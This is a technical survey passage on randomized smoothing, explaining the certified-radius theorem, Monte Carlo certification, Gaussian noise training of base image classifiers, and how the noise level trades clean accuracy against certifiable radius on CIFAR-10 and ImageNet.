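# Training base classifiers for randomized smoothing

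## What randomized smoothing requires of the base classifier

Randomized smoothing turns an image classifier into one that provably resists small, deliberate changes to its input. It adds different random noise to each of many copies of an image, classifies every copy with the same neural network, and returns the most common class. The size of the majority determines a distance within which no change to the pixels can alter the result. The proof holds for any network, but in practice the distance is zero or close to it unless the network can recognize images under heavy noise, which ordinary networks cannot. Much of the research on smoothing since 2018 has therefore focused on training networks to do so.

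Adversarial perturbations are changes to an input that an attacker chooses to make a classifier wrong. Given an image that a network classifies correctly, an attacker can usually find a change too slight for a person to notice that makes the network return another class, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) still takes the sensitivity of modern classifiers to small perturbations as its starting point. Many early defenses worked only against the attacks their designers had tried, and stronger attacks later broke them. A certificate instead proves that no perturbation below a given size can succeed. Most certification methods other than smoothing analyze a network's internals, which ties them to particular architectures. In 2019 none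 of them could handle a network large enough for ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Smoothing only needs to query the network, so it works with networks of any size or architecture.

"Size" here means the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of norm 1.0 can change one pixel by its full range of 255 gray levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Published results mostly concern radii between 0.25 and about 3.

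### The certificate

The base classifier, written f, is the network that someone trains. It can be any function that takes an image and returns a class. The smoothed classifier, written g, has no weights of its own. At an image x it returns the class that f most often gives to noisy copies of x:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise ε is Gaussian and independent in every coordinate, and its standard deviation σ is the noise level. Write p_A for the probability that f returns the winning class on a noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class at every point closer to x than

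R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the standard normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 gives 0 and 0.9 gives about 1.28. Lecuyer and colleagues had earlier proposed smoothing as a provable defense with a smaller radius, which Li and colleagues then enlarged. The 2019 formula gives the largest radius that can be proved when p_A is the only thing known about f.

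An attacker who shifts the image by a vector δ also shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it, so some copies move out of the region where f predicts the winning class. That class loses the most votes when the other classes occupy everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, on the side toward which the cloud moves. The worst base classifier consistent with p_A is therefore linear. Along the direction of δ, the cloud is a one-dimensional Gaussian, and the boundary is σ Φ⁻¹(p_A) from its center. After the shift, the winning class keeps at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the votes. This share stays above one half until the center of the cloud reaches the boundary, when ‖δ‖ equals R.

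Neural networks are not linear, so the true distance to the nearest successful attack may be longer than the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which g gives the same answer everywhere but the certificate covers only an arbitrarily small ball. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the robust radius, which is the true distance and is very hard to compute, from the certified radius, which is a lower bound on it. The literature on training uses the certified radius.

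The theorem also has a longer form, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the probability of the runner-up class. Replacing p_B with its upper bound, 1 − p_A, gives the short form. This usually reduces the certified radius only slightly because, as Cohen and colleagues observed, the remaining probability tends to fall on a single class. The difference matters mainly at high noise levels, where the remaining probability may be spread over many classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the long form can then certify a positive radius even when p_A is below one half, while the short form certifies nothing. The standard certification procedure nonetheless uses the short form.

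A calculation at σ = 0.5 gives a feel for the formula:

| p_A | Φ⁻¹(p_A) | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 1.55 |

At σ = 0.5, raising p_A from 0.9 to 0.99 wins nine more votes in a hundred and adds 0.52 to the radius, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 wins less than one more vote in a hundred and still adds 0.38. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point at σ = 1, where the second step lifts the radius from 2.3 to 3.0, as much as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76. A network that classifies nine out of ten noisy copies correctly is therefore mediocre by this measure. The radius also grows in proportion to σ if p_A stays the same, but p_A generally falls as σ increases because noisier images are harder to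 classify.

### Counting votes and averaging probabilities

The smoothed classifier counts votes, which makes training by gradient descent awkward. Gradient descent makes small adjustments to a network's weights in a direction that lowers a loss. With a finite number of noisy copies, the vote count is a sum of zeros and ones. A tiny adjustment to the weights almost always leaves every vote unchanged, so the gradient of the count is zero almost everywhere.

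Training methods avoid this problem by using the probabilities that the network computes for each class, through a final operation called softmax, before it picks one. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) calls the function that returns these probabilities a soft classifier, F, and the function that returns only the top class a hard classifier. The soft smoothed classifier averages F(x + ε) over the noise ε instead of counting votes. This average varies smoothly with the network's weights, so it can be used in a loss function.

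The hard and soft versions can give different measures of robustness for the same image. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy, that class wins every vote, so the hard version has p_A = 1, while the soft average is only 0.6. If another network gives the correct class 0.99 on six copies out of ten and 0.01 on the other four, the soft average is again about 0.6, but p_A is also 0.6. Multiplying the network's raw scores by a large constant, the inverse temperature, before applying softmax narrows the gap, because each set of probabilities approaches a plain vote as the constant grows. Salman and colleagues warn that a larger constant also makes the optimization harder.

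The soft version can also be certified. Salman and colleagues gave a second proof of the 2019 theorem, based on how fast a smoothed function can change. Averaging any function with values between 0 and 1 over Gaussian noise and then applying Φ⁻¹ gives a function that changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. This holds for probabilities as well as votes, and Zhai and colleagues used it to derive a radius for the soft smoothed classifier, with average probabilities in place of vote shares. However, practitioners usually train with the soft version and certify the hard one, so the training loss is a proxy for the quantity they certify.

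### Certifying one image

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so certification estimates it by sampling. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues, which almost all later work uses, first runs 100 noisy copies of the input through the base classifier and takes the most frequent class as its candidate for the most probable class. It then runs 100,000 fresh copies, counts how many receive that class, and uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method for proportions, to compute a lower bound on p_A. The second batch has to be fresh because the bound is valid only for a class chosen before the counting starts. If the bound exceeds one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius σ Φ⁻¹(bound); otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a radius within which g is not constant is at most 0.001. The number of copies in the second batch, n, is called the certification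 budget.

Certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card to certify one image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, and they report 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Prediction without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds for 100 copies of an ImageNet image. The number of copies used has varied since then. Zargarbashi and colleagues use 2,000 in all per image and still regard the computation as the main obstacle to deployment.

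The budget also limits the certified radius. In the best case, all n copies receive the same class. If the true probability of that class were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ. The procedure can rule out only values of p for which pⁿ is below 0.001, so the highest lower bound it can report is 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100,000, that is about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8. No image can therefore receive a certified radius above about 3.8σ, even if the network classifies every copy correctly. This limit grows slowly with n, from about 3.2σ for 10,000 copies to 4.3σ for a million.

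This ceiling explains why, in published curves, the share of images that a network can certify declines gradually as the radius grows and then drops to zero at a single point. At σ = 0.25 the ceiling is about 0.95, so the CIFAR-10 network of Cohen and colleagues certifies 25% of test images at radius 0.75 and none at radius 1.0. Because the ceiling depends on the sampling budget and not on the quality of the network, results obtained with different budgets are not strictly comparable at large radii.

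### Scoring a test set

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. Wrong answers count as failures however robust they are, and so do abstentions. The published figures are approximate because each certificate has a small chance of being false, but Cohen and colleagues computed a rigorous lower bound for one ImageNet model and found the difference negligible. They certified all of the CIFAR-10 test set but only 500 ImageNet images, which is a small sample for comparing later methods that differ by a point or two. Certified accuracy at radius 0 is also called clean accuracy. It is the accuracy of the smoothed classifier g on unperturbed images, to which g still adds its own noise, and not the accuracy of the base classifier f on the same images without noise.

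Certified accuracy is a curve, and the curves of two models often cross, one being better at small radii and the other at large ones. Zhai and colleagues therefore introduced a single number, the average certified radius (ACR). It is the mean certified radius over the test set, with misclassified images counted as 0:

ACR = (1/N) Σ R(x) · 1{g(x) = y},

where N is the number of test images, y is the correct class of x, and the last factor is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

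A made-up test set of four images shows how the measures relate. Suppose σ is 0.5, there is no sampling error, and the base classifier returns the correct class on 99.9%, 90%, 60% and 30% of the noisy copies of the four images, respectively. The first three images have radii of 1.55, 0.64 and 0.13, and the fourth counts as 0. Clean accuracy is then 75%, certified accuracy is 50% at radius 0.5 and 25% at radius 1.0, and the ACR is 0.58. Two thirds of that ACR comes from the first image. Sun and colleagues later based their case against the ACR on this kind of imbalance.

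### Why a network trained on clean images fails

The certificate holds for any base classifier, but the amount of noise makes it hard to simply download a good network and smooth it. Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a length close to σ√d, which is large for images because they have so many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers, so noise at σ = 0.5 moves it a distance of about 28. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, the distance is about 194. The largest certifiable radius at this noise level with the standard budget is 1.9. The noise is many times larger than the perturbations it protects against, and Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of it as drowning them out.

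Almost none of the noisy copies lie near the original image or any other clean image. Cohen and colleagues describe the distributions of natural images and their noisy versions as having virtually no overlap once σ is moderately high. A network trained only on clean images has had no chance to learn how to classify noisy ones, so it may be excellent at x and close to useless at x + ε. The certificate depends entirely on the network's predictions at x + ε.

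*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun et al., 2020) compared smoothed networks that had ordinary training with smoothed networks of the same architecture trained on noisy images, choosing the best noise level for each radius. On ImageNet, the ordinary network had a certified accuracy of 32% at radius 0.25, where light noise is enough, against 62% for the noise-trained one. At radius 0.5 the figures were 4% and 52%, and at radius 1.0 the ordinary network certified nothing. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network did poorly even at radius 0.25, with a certified accuracy of 7% against 59%. Its clean accuracy after smoothing was about 10%, no better than guessing among the ten classes.

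In the last pair of figures, most of the few correct answers came with a certificate, which seems odd at first. One plausible explanation is that the network assigned nearly all noisy images to the same one or two classes. Its predictions would then be very stable, with a high p_A, but usually for the wrong class. Stability under noise is easy to get by itself, since a network that always answers "cat" is perfectly stable, but it is useless without accuracy.

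More recently, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, show that certified accuracy still falls sharply on both datasets when the base classifier is trained without noise. They count this dependence on noise training as one of the two main practical limits of smoothing, along with the computation that certification requires, because it undercuts the promise that smoothing can be added to any finished model.

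Given the theorem, the base classifier has to classify very noisy images well, which is a more familiar learning problem than anticipating attacks. Training therefore aims to raise p_A for the correct class. An image counts toward certified accuracy only if its p_A exceeds one half. Above that threshold, p_A should be as close to 1 as possible, because about two thirds of the radius attainable with the standard budget lies above p_A = 0.9. Training thus has two goals, to get as many images as possible past one half and to bring as many of those as possible close to 1, and a method that does better on one goal may do worse on the other.

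## Training on images with Gaussian noise added (2018–2019)

The most direct way to get a network to classify noisy images well is to train it on noisy images. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) did this in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, which introduced smoothing as a provable defense. Their method, PixelDP, takes its proof from differential privacy, a theory of how to randomize a computation on a database so that changing one record barely changes the distribution of outputs. PixelDP treats the pixels of an image as the records. It adds random noise inside the network and averages the class scores over many draws of the noise, which produces a soft smoothed classifier. It certifies a prediction if the top average score is far enough ahead of the others.

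The proof depends only on the noise at prediction time, so in principle one could train a network normally and add noise only when predicting. Lecuyer and colleagues report that this gave near-zero certified accuracy. They therefore added noise during training too, keeping the original loss and optimizer. Each training example gets a single draw of noise, and only prediction averages over many draws. They reasoned that a network that gives the true label high scores at random points around x also gives it a high average score there, which widens its lead over the other labels.

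In PixelDP, noise can be added at several points in the network. If it is added after the first layer, training can scale up that layer's weights until the noise is relatively small, which voids the guarantee. Lecuyer and colleagues prevented this by keeping the layer's sensitivity to its input constant throughout training. For ImageNet, they added the noise inside a small, separate autoencoder, placed the autoencoder in front of an already trained classifier, and fine-tuned the classifier for 20,000 steps. Their ImageNet and CIFAR-10 models reached 60% certified accuracy at radius 0.1, but ordinary accuracy fell by about nine points.

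### One training step

Cohen and colleagues adopted the recipe in its simplest form. They added Gaussian noise to the image itself, where no trainable weights come before it, and trained at the same noise level σ that they later used for certification. In Gaussian training, one step on a minibatch, a small random batch of labeled images, goes as follows:

1. Apply a random crop and a random horizontal flip to each image, as in ordinary training.
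2. Draw fresh noise ε from N(0, σ²I) for each image and add it to the pixel values.
3. Standardize each color channel by subtracting its mean over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Run the noisy images through the network and compute the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the softmax probability of the correct class, averaged over the batch.
5. Adjust the weights by one step of gradient descent on this loss.

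The order of steps 2 and 3 matters. The standard deviation of a CIFAR-10 color channel is about 0.2, so noise at σ = 0.5 is about 2.5 times as large as the normal variation in pixel values. If the same noise were added after standardizing, its standard deviation would be only about 0.1 on the original scale, and the certified radius would be in standardized units. Cohen and colleagues made standardization the first layer of the network, so both σ and the radius are in original pixel units.

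Apart from the added noise, this is ordinary training, with one forward and one backward pass per image. Training the ImageNet network took about three days on four GPUs.

### From noisy votes to cross-entropy

Cohen and colleagues give a short justification for using cross-entropy here. Let p be the probability that the base classifier f returns the correct class c on a noisy copy of a training image x. As their goal they take the sum of log p over the training set. For one image, this is

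log p = log E[ 1{f(x + ε) = c} ],

where E averages over the noise and the expression in braces counts 1 for a correct vote and 0 for a wrong one. Since gradient descent cannot work with votes, they replace the vote with F_c(x + ε), the softmax probability of the correct class:

log p ≈ log E[ F_c(x + ε) ].

The right-hand side is the log of the probability that the soft smoothed classifier gives to the correct class. The last step uses Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm is a concave function, the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs:

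log E[ F_c(x + ε) ] ≥ E[ log F_c(x + ε) ].

The right-hand side is the negative cross-entropy averaged over the noise, which Gaussian training estimates with one noise draw per image. Lowering the loss therefore raises a lower bound on the soft smoothed classifier's log-probability of the correct class, and that log-probability approximates the goal.

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) restates the argument in terms of losses. Smoothing requires a low loss on the averaged prediction, while noise augmentation minimizes the average loss of the individual predictions. The paper describes the average loss as a lower bound on the loss of the averaged prediction, but the direction reverses for a loss, so it is an upper bound.

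Replacing votes with softmax probabilities swaps the hard smoothed classifier for the soft one, and the two can differ widely. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.55 on every noisy copy, every vote is already correct and log p is at its maximum of 0, but the soft version is log 0.55, or −0.60. Training will therefore keep raising these probabilities even though it can't improve any vote.

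A cruder argument avoids this approximation. When f misclassifies a noisy copy, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy on that copy is at least log 2, about 0.69. The share of wrong votes is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.69. For example, an average loss of 0.07 over the noisy copies of an image guarantees that p is at least about 0.9. A low enough loss therefore implies a certificate, although an image with a high loss may still have one.

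The gap in Jensen's inequality depends on how much the softmax probability varies between noisy copies. The two networks in the earlier example both have a soft average of about 0.6. For the network that gives 0.6 on every copy, the log of the average and the average of the logs are both −0.51. For the network that gives 0.99 on six copies out of ten and 0.01 on the rest, the log of the average is still −0.51, but the average of the logs falls to −1.85. Cross-entropy thus heavily penalizes confident mistakes on individual copies. This is useful here because the steadier network also wins more votes. Stability training later added a separate term to the loss to encourage this steadiness.

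The average loss can also rank two networks in the wrong order. A network that gives the correct class 0.99 on nine noisy copies out of ten and 0.01 on the tenth has an average loss of 0.47, lower than the 0.60 of the network that always gives 0.55. But it loses a tenth of its votes, while the network with the higher loss loses none. At σ = 0.5 its certified radius is therefore 0.64, compared with a ceiling of about 1.9 for the other network. With a single noisy copy per image, the two sides of the inequality have the same estimate. Averaging the probabilities of several copies before taking the logarithm would bring the loss closer to the left side, but it requires several passes through the network for each image.

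The biggest departure from the certified radius comes before either step, in the choice of log p as the goal:

| Change in p | Gain in log p | Gain in certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.38 |

Raising an image's share of correct votes from 10% to 40% adds more to the goal than any other change in the table, but the image still gets no certificate. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds almost nothing to the goal but a lot to the radius, because the logarithm flattens out as p approaches 1 while Φ⁻¹ becomes steep. The derivation therefore justifies Gaussian training as a way to get more noisy votes right, but it gives no reason to think that the resulting network's radii are as large as they could be.

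### Training with more, less or no noise

The derivation assumes the same noise in training and in certification. To test this choice, Cohen and colleagues fixed the certification noise at σ = 0.50 and varied the training noise. Certified accuracy was lower when the two levels differed, and too little training noise seemed to lower it more than too much.

A mismatch between the training and smoothing noise levels may hurt because the length of the noise vector hardly varies at a given level. On CIFAR-10 it is close to 14 at σ = 0.25 and twice that at σ = 0.5, so a network trained at one level sees almost no examples from the other. This does not explain why training with too much noise is safer than training with too little. One plausible reason is that image features recognizable under heavy noise are also present under lighter noise, while the reverse need not hold.

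Training with no noise at all is the extreme case. Lin and colleagues certified networks with and without noise in training, at σ = 0.5 and with 100,000 noisy copies per image. On CIFAR-10 they followed the training procedure of Cohen and colleagues and simply left the noise out for the clean-trained network. The table gives certified accuracy in percent:

| Radius | CIFAR-10, trained without noise | CIFAR-10, trained with noise | ImageNet, trained without noise | ImageNet, trained with noise |
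|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4 | 63.4 | 0.4 | 56.5 |
| 0.25 | 4.8 | 51.8 | 0.4 | 52.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 41.4 | 0.2 | 45.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 0.0 | 34.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the clean-trained network does slightly worse than random guessing, which is possible because abstentions count as failures. The ImageNet result is far below the 32% at radius 0.25 in the 2020 comparison, which allowed lighter noise at small radii. At σ = 0.5, almost everything smoothing achieves on either dataset depends on training with noise.

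Lin and colleagues propose a certification method meant to remove this dependence, and they report 85.4% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 with a network trained without noise. Their method approximates the network by a linear function around the clean image, uses this to derive an approximate distribution of class probabilities, and samples from that distribution instead of counting the network's votes on noisy images. The certificate, however, needs a lower bound on the real p_A. Real votes from a clean-trained network of the same design gave 8.4% accuracy, so the approximation evidently does not describe how such a network behaves under noise this heavy, and the result is not good evidence that noise training is unnecessary.

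### When noise training helps in theory

*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) shows that noise training also makes a network less expressive by shrinking the set of functions it can realize on the training data, though it narrows the gap between accuracy on training images and accuracy on test images. In experiments with random labels, these effects came from the noise in training, not from smoothing the trained network.

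Pal and Sulam (2023) proved in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* that whether the trade is worth making depends on the data. They consider two classes, 0 and 1, and allow the size of the training noise, α, to differ from that of the smoothing noise, β. They write h(x) for the probability that input x belongs to class 1. They assume perfect learning, so a classifier trained on clean data returns 1 exactly where h is at least one half. A classifier trained on noisy data does the same with h replaced by its average over the noise around x. (This replacement is exact only if inputs are spread evenly; otherwise the average should give more weight to more common inputs.) They then compare the smoothed classifier's error on unperturbed inputs with and without training noise.

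The outcome depends on the distance between separate regions of class 1, which they call the interference distance. Suppose these regions are balls that lie farther apart than either the training noise or the smoothing noise reaches. Near the edge of a ball, more than half of the surroundings belong to class 0, so averaging over noise moves the boundary inward. Training with noise therefore shrinks every ball, and smoothing shrinks it again. For such data, any training noise that reaches less than the interference distance increases the error.

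When the regions lie close together, noise can instead fill the gaps between them. Pal and Sulam's proof contains a one-dimensional example with uniform noise. Inputs are spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25, and all belong to class 1 except those in a gap of width 0.04 in the middle. Points outside the interval count as class 0. Smoothing takes a vote over a window of width 0.93 around the input. The classifier trained on clean data returns class 1 on a total length of 0.46, which is 49.5% of the window, so class 0 wins narrowly everywhere and the smoothed classifier is wrong on the 92% of inputs that belong to class 1.

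If the training noise covers a window of width 0.1, class 1 fills 60% of this window even in the middle of the gap, so the trained classifier returns 1 across the gap. Its class-1 region grows to 0.50, or 54% of the smoothing window for inputs near the center, and the smoothed classifier returns 1 throughout the interval. It is wrong only in the gap, so the error is 8%. If the gap is 0.06 wide instead, class 0 fills 60% of the training window at the gap's center. The trained classifier then still returns 0 in the gap, and the error is 88% with or without training noise.

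With a gap of 0.04, the argument works only if the smoothing window is between 0.92 and 1.00 wide and the training window is between 0.08 and 0.46 wide. The general theorem has similar conditions. The smoothing noise must be heavy enough to erase class 1 from the classifier trained on clean data, but not so heavy that it also erases the filled-in region. The training noise must fill the gaps without shrinking the region at its outer edges, and class 1 must make up more than half of the inputs. Pal and Sulam prove that distributions of this kind exist, but not that every distribution with closely packed regions benefits.

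They also derive an upper bound on the added error for any data on a bounded domain. They place a ball inside each region of either class, where h differs from one half by at least some margin, and shrink it by an amount that grows with both α and β. The added error is at most the share of inputs that lie outside all the shrunken balls. This bound is smallest without training noise (α = 0), but an upper bound cannot show that noise does harm, and this one is tight only for special cases such as the well-separated balls.

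In simulations with discs of radius 10 scattered over a square, training noise never helped when the discs were at least 3 units apart. At smaller distances, it helped if the smoothing noise was strong enough. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, some training noise always gave a lower error than none. Pal and Sulam infer that real images resemble the closely spaced discs. But nobody has an efficient way to measure the interference distance of real data, so the inference rests on the same benefit it is meant to explain.

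The collapse that Lin and colleagues measured could also have a simpler explanation, which is that a real network trained only on clean images has not learned to classify noisy ones. Pal and Sulam's theory leaves this out, because their classifier trained on clean data is right about every point in the space, including points unlike any training example. They extend part of their analysis to imperfect learning, but their result on harmful noise still assumes that the learned function is close to the ideal one everywhere. The theory does show that training on noise can help even a learner that already classifies noisy images correctly, and that it can also hurt such a learner.

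In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Pal and Sulam also found that the best training noise level can differ from the smoothing noise level. This is compatible with the mismatch experiment of Cohen and colleagues, because Pal and Sulam measured only the error on unperturbed inputs. A training noise level that raises p_A above one half for more images may still lower p_A for images that were already above one half, which would reduce certified accuracy at larger radii.

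Cohen and colleagues suspected that Gaussian training left room for improvement. They suggested training the base classifier to maximize the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy at a chosen radius r. An image would then count as a success only if p exceeded Φ(r/σ). At σ = 0.5, this threshold is 0.84 for a radius of 0.5 and 0.98 for a radius of 1.0. Cross-entropy on noisy images has no such threshold and does not involve r.

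## The noise level: larger radii against lower clean accuracy (2019–2021)

Gaussian training has no target radius, but its noise level σ largely decides which radii a network can certify. More noise increases the radius that a given p_A earns, but it also lowers p_A. Cohen and colleagues measured the balance by training a separate network for each noise level and certifying it with the same amount of noise. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent:

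| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

Clean accuracy, shown in the column for radius 0, falls from 83% to 47% as the noise increases. At large radii, the networks trained with more noise do better. The networks for σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00 both certify 22% of images at radius 1.0, and the σ = 1.00 network certifies more beyond that. The zeros appear because sampling cannot certify a radius above about 3.8σ.

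ImageNet shows the same pattern over a wider range of radii:

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

A summary table in the main text of the same paper lists σ = 0.50 as the best level at radius 2.0. This must be an error, because the largest radius that can be certified at that level is 1.9. The 19% comes from the network for σ = 1.00, whose clean accuracy is 44%.

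### Sampling limits small noise, lost votes limit large noise

A simple example separates the two forces. Suppose the base classifier gives one class to every input whose first coordinate lies between −1 and 1, and another class to everything else. The first class then fills a slab of half-width 1. For an input in the middle of the slab, only the noise along the first coordinate matters, so

p_A = 2Φ(1/σ) − 1.

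The input is at distance 1 from both edges, so no certificate can honestly exceed 1 by much. The table compares the radius for an exactly known p_A with the radius that certification would typically return from 100,000 noisy copies:

| σ | p_A | Radius from exact p_A | Typical radius from 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost exactly 1 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.99994 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.9545 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
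| 1.0 | 0.683 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 1.5 | 0.495 | none | none |

At σ = 0.1 every copy stays inside the slab, and the ceiling of 3.8σ limits the radius to 0.38. At σ = 0.25 the ceiling is 0.95, but the procedure reaches it only if all the copies agree, and about six in 100,000 usually land outside. From σ = 0.5 upward, sampling hardly affects the radius, and the main limit is the loss of votes. At σ = 1.5 the class no longer has a majority even in the middle of its slab.

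As σ grows, the certified radius shrinks faster than the smoothed classifier's real robustness. At σ = 1.0, the smoothed classifier still gives the slab's class to every input within 0.93 of the middle, but the certified radius at the middle is only 0.48. The noisy samples that miss the slab are split evenly between its two sides, but the formula uses only their total probability and assumes the worst case, in which they all fall on one side.

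Cohen and colleagues proved that when a class instead fills everything on one side of a flat boundary, smoothing doesn't move the boundary, and the exact certified radius equals the distance to it at any noise level. An input at distance 1 has a radius of 1 whether σ is 0.1 or 10, apart from sampling error. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, plotted the certified radius for this case with sampling included. It falls toward zero for small σ, and at σ = 1 it stops growing at about 4 however far the input is from the boundary. If boundaries were flat, there would therefore be good reason to use plenty of noise. Noise lowers clean accuracy when class regions are limited in width, as the slab is.

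### How much of the loss is abstention

Abstentions account for most of the decline in clean accuracy. Súkeník and colleagues broke down the results of the standard evaluation by noise level, in percent:

| σ | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 81.4 | 3.8 | 14.8 |
| 0.25 | 74.8 | 8.6 | 16.6 |
| 0.50 | 65.2 | 16.6 | 18.2 |
| 1.00 | 47.2 | 29.0 | 23.8 |

Accuracy drops by 34 points from the lightest to the heaviest noise, 25 from additional abstentions and 9 from additional errors. Under heavy noise, the votes of the noisy copies are spread over more classes, so the leading class often gets less than half of them, even when it is correct and well ahead of the runner-up. Súkeník and colleagues suggest using the long form of the certificate or drawing more copies to reduce abstentions. Neither helps with the 24% of images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong at σ = 1.00.

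### Why class regions shrink and vanish

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, by Mohapatra and colleagues, explains the errors geometrically. A class region is the set of inputs that a classifier assigns to one class. Wherever a region bulges outward, smoothing moves its edge inward, as it does with Pal and Sulam's well-separated balls.

The simplest region is a ball of radius R. Noise is least likely to carry an input out of the ball from the center, so the center is the last point to lose its majority as σ grows. It keeps the majority only while the noise vector is usually shorter than R. In d dimensions that vector's length is close to σ√d, so the region disappears when σ reaches roughly R/√d. With c classes, a class might win with as little as 1/c of the votes, and Mohapatra and colleagues proved that any region inside such a ball has vanished once σ exceeds R√(c/d).

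The ball vanishes at much lower noise levels in higher dimensions. With two classes and R = 1, it vanishes at σ = 0.651 in 3 dimensions, 0.184 in 30 and 0.141 in 50. The same calculation gives about 0.018 for the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, where a ball-shaped class region would need a radius of almost 28 to avoid vanishing at σ = 0.5.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, all possible d-dimensional images fit in a ball of radius √d/2. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that if a class region lies within the volume that the training images span, no point in it can be certified once σ exceeds about 0.71, whatever the dimension. Yet at σ = 1.00, the CIFAR-10 network of Cohen and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 47% and certifies 14% of images at radius 1.5. Its class regions must therefore extend far beyond the set of valid images. This is expected because heavy noise pushes many pixel values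 below 0 or above 1, and Gaussian training teaches the network to label these noisy images correctly.

Regions that extend without limit in some directions can still shrink. Mohapatra and colleagues model them as cones. Smoothing moves the tip of a cone inward by a distance proportional to σ, but the cone never vanishes. With two classes, every cone narrower than a half-space shrinks this way. With more classes, their proof covers even very wide cones, whose sides make an angle of less than 83.2° with the axis for CIFAR-10 and 75.2° for ImageNet. Narrower cones limit the certified radius more. For a point on the axis of a cone in 25 dimensions, the best certified radius at any noise level is 84% of the distance to the cone's surface if the angle is 80°, and 49% if it is 10°.

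Súkeník and colleagues showed the effect with a small network trained on two-dimensional data, in which one class occupies a thin wedge of a disc and the other occupies the rest. As σ grows, the smoothed classifier's wedge shrinks, noticeably from σ = 1, and it has almost disappeared by σ = 4. In the limit of infinite noise on a bounded input space, the smoothed classifier assigns every input to the class that takes up the most volume.

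### Unequal harm to classes

If some classes occupy more enclosed regions than others, noise should hurt them more. Mohapatra and colleagues trained and smoothed CIFAR-10 networks at seven noise levels and recorded the accuracy of the worst and the best of the ten classes. They also computed the ACR and the mean certified radius over correctly classified images only:

| σ | Worst class (%) | Best class (%) | ACR | Mean radius, correct images only |
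|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8 | 93.4 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4 | 89.2 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42.4 | 81.9 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8 | 72.8 | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 1.50 | 9.8 | 61.2 | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| 2.00 | 5.4 | 53.2 | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3.00 | 1.2 | 41.0 | 0.32 | 1.80 |

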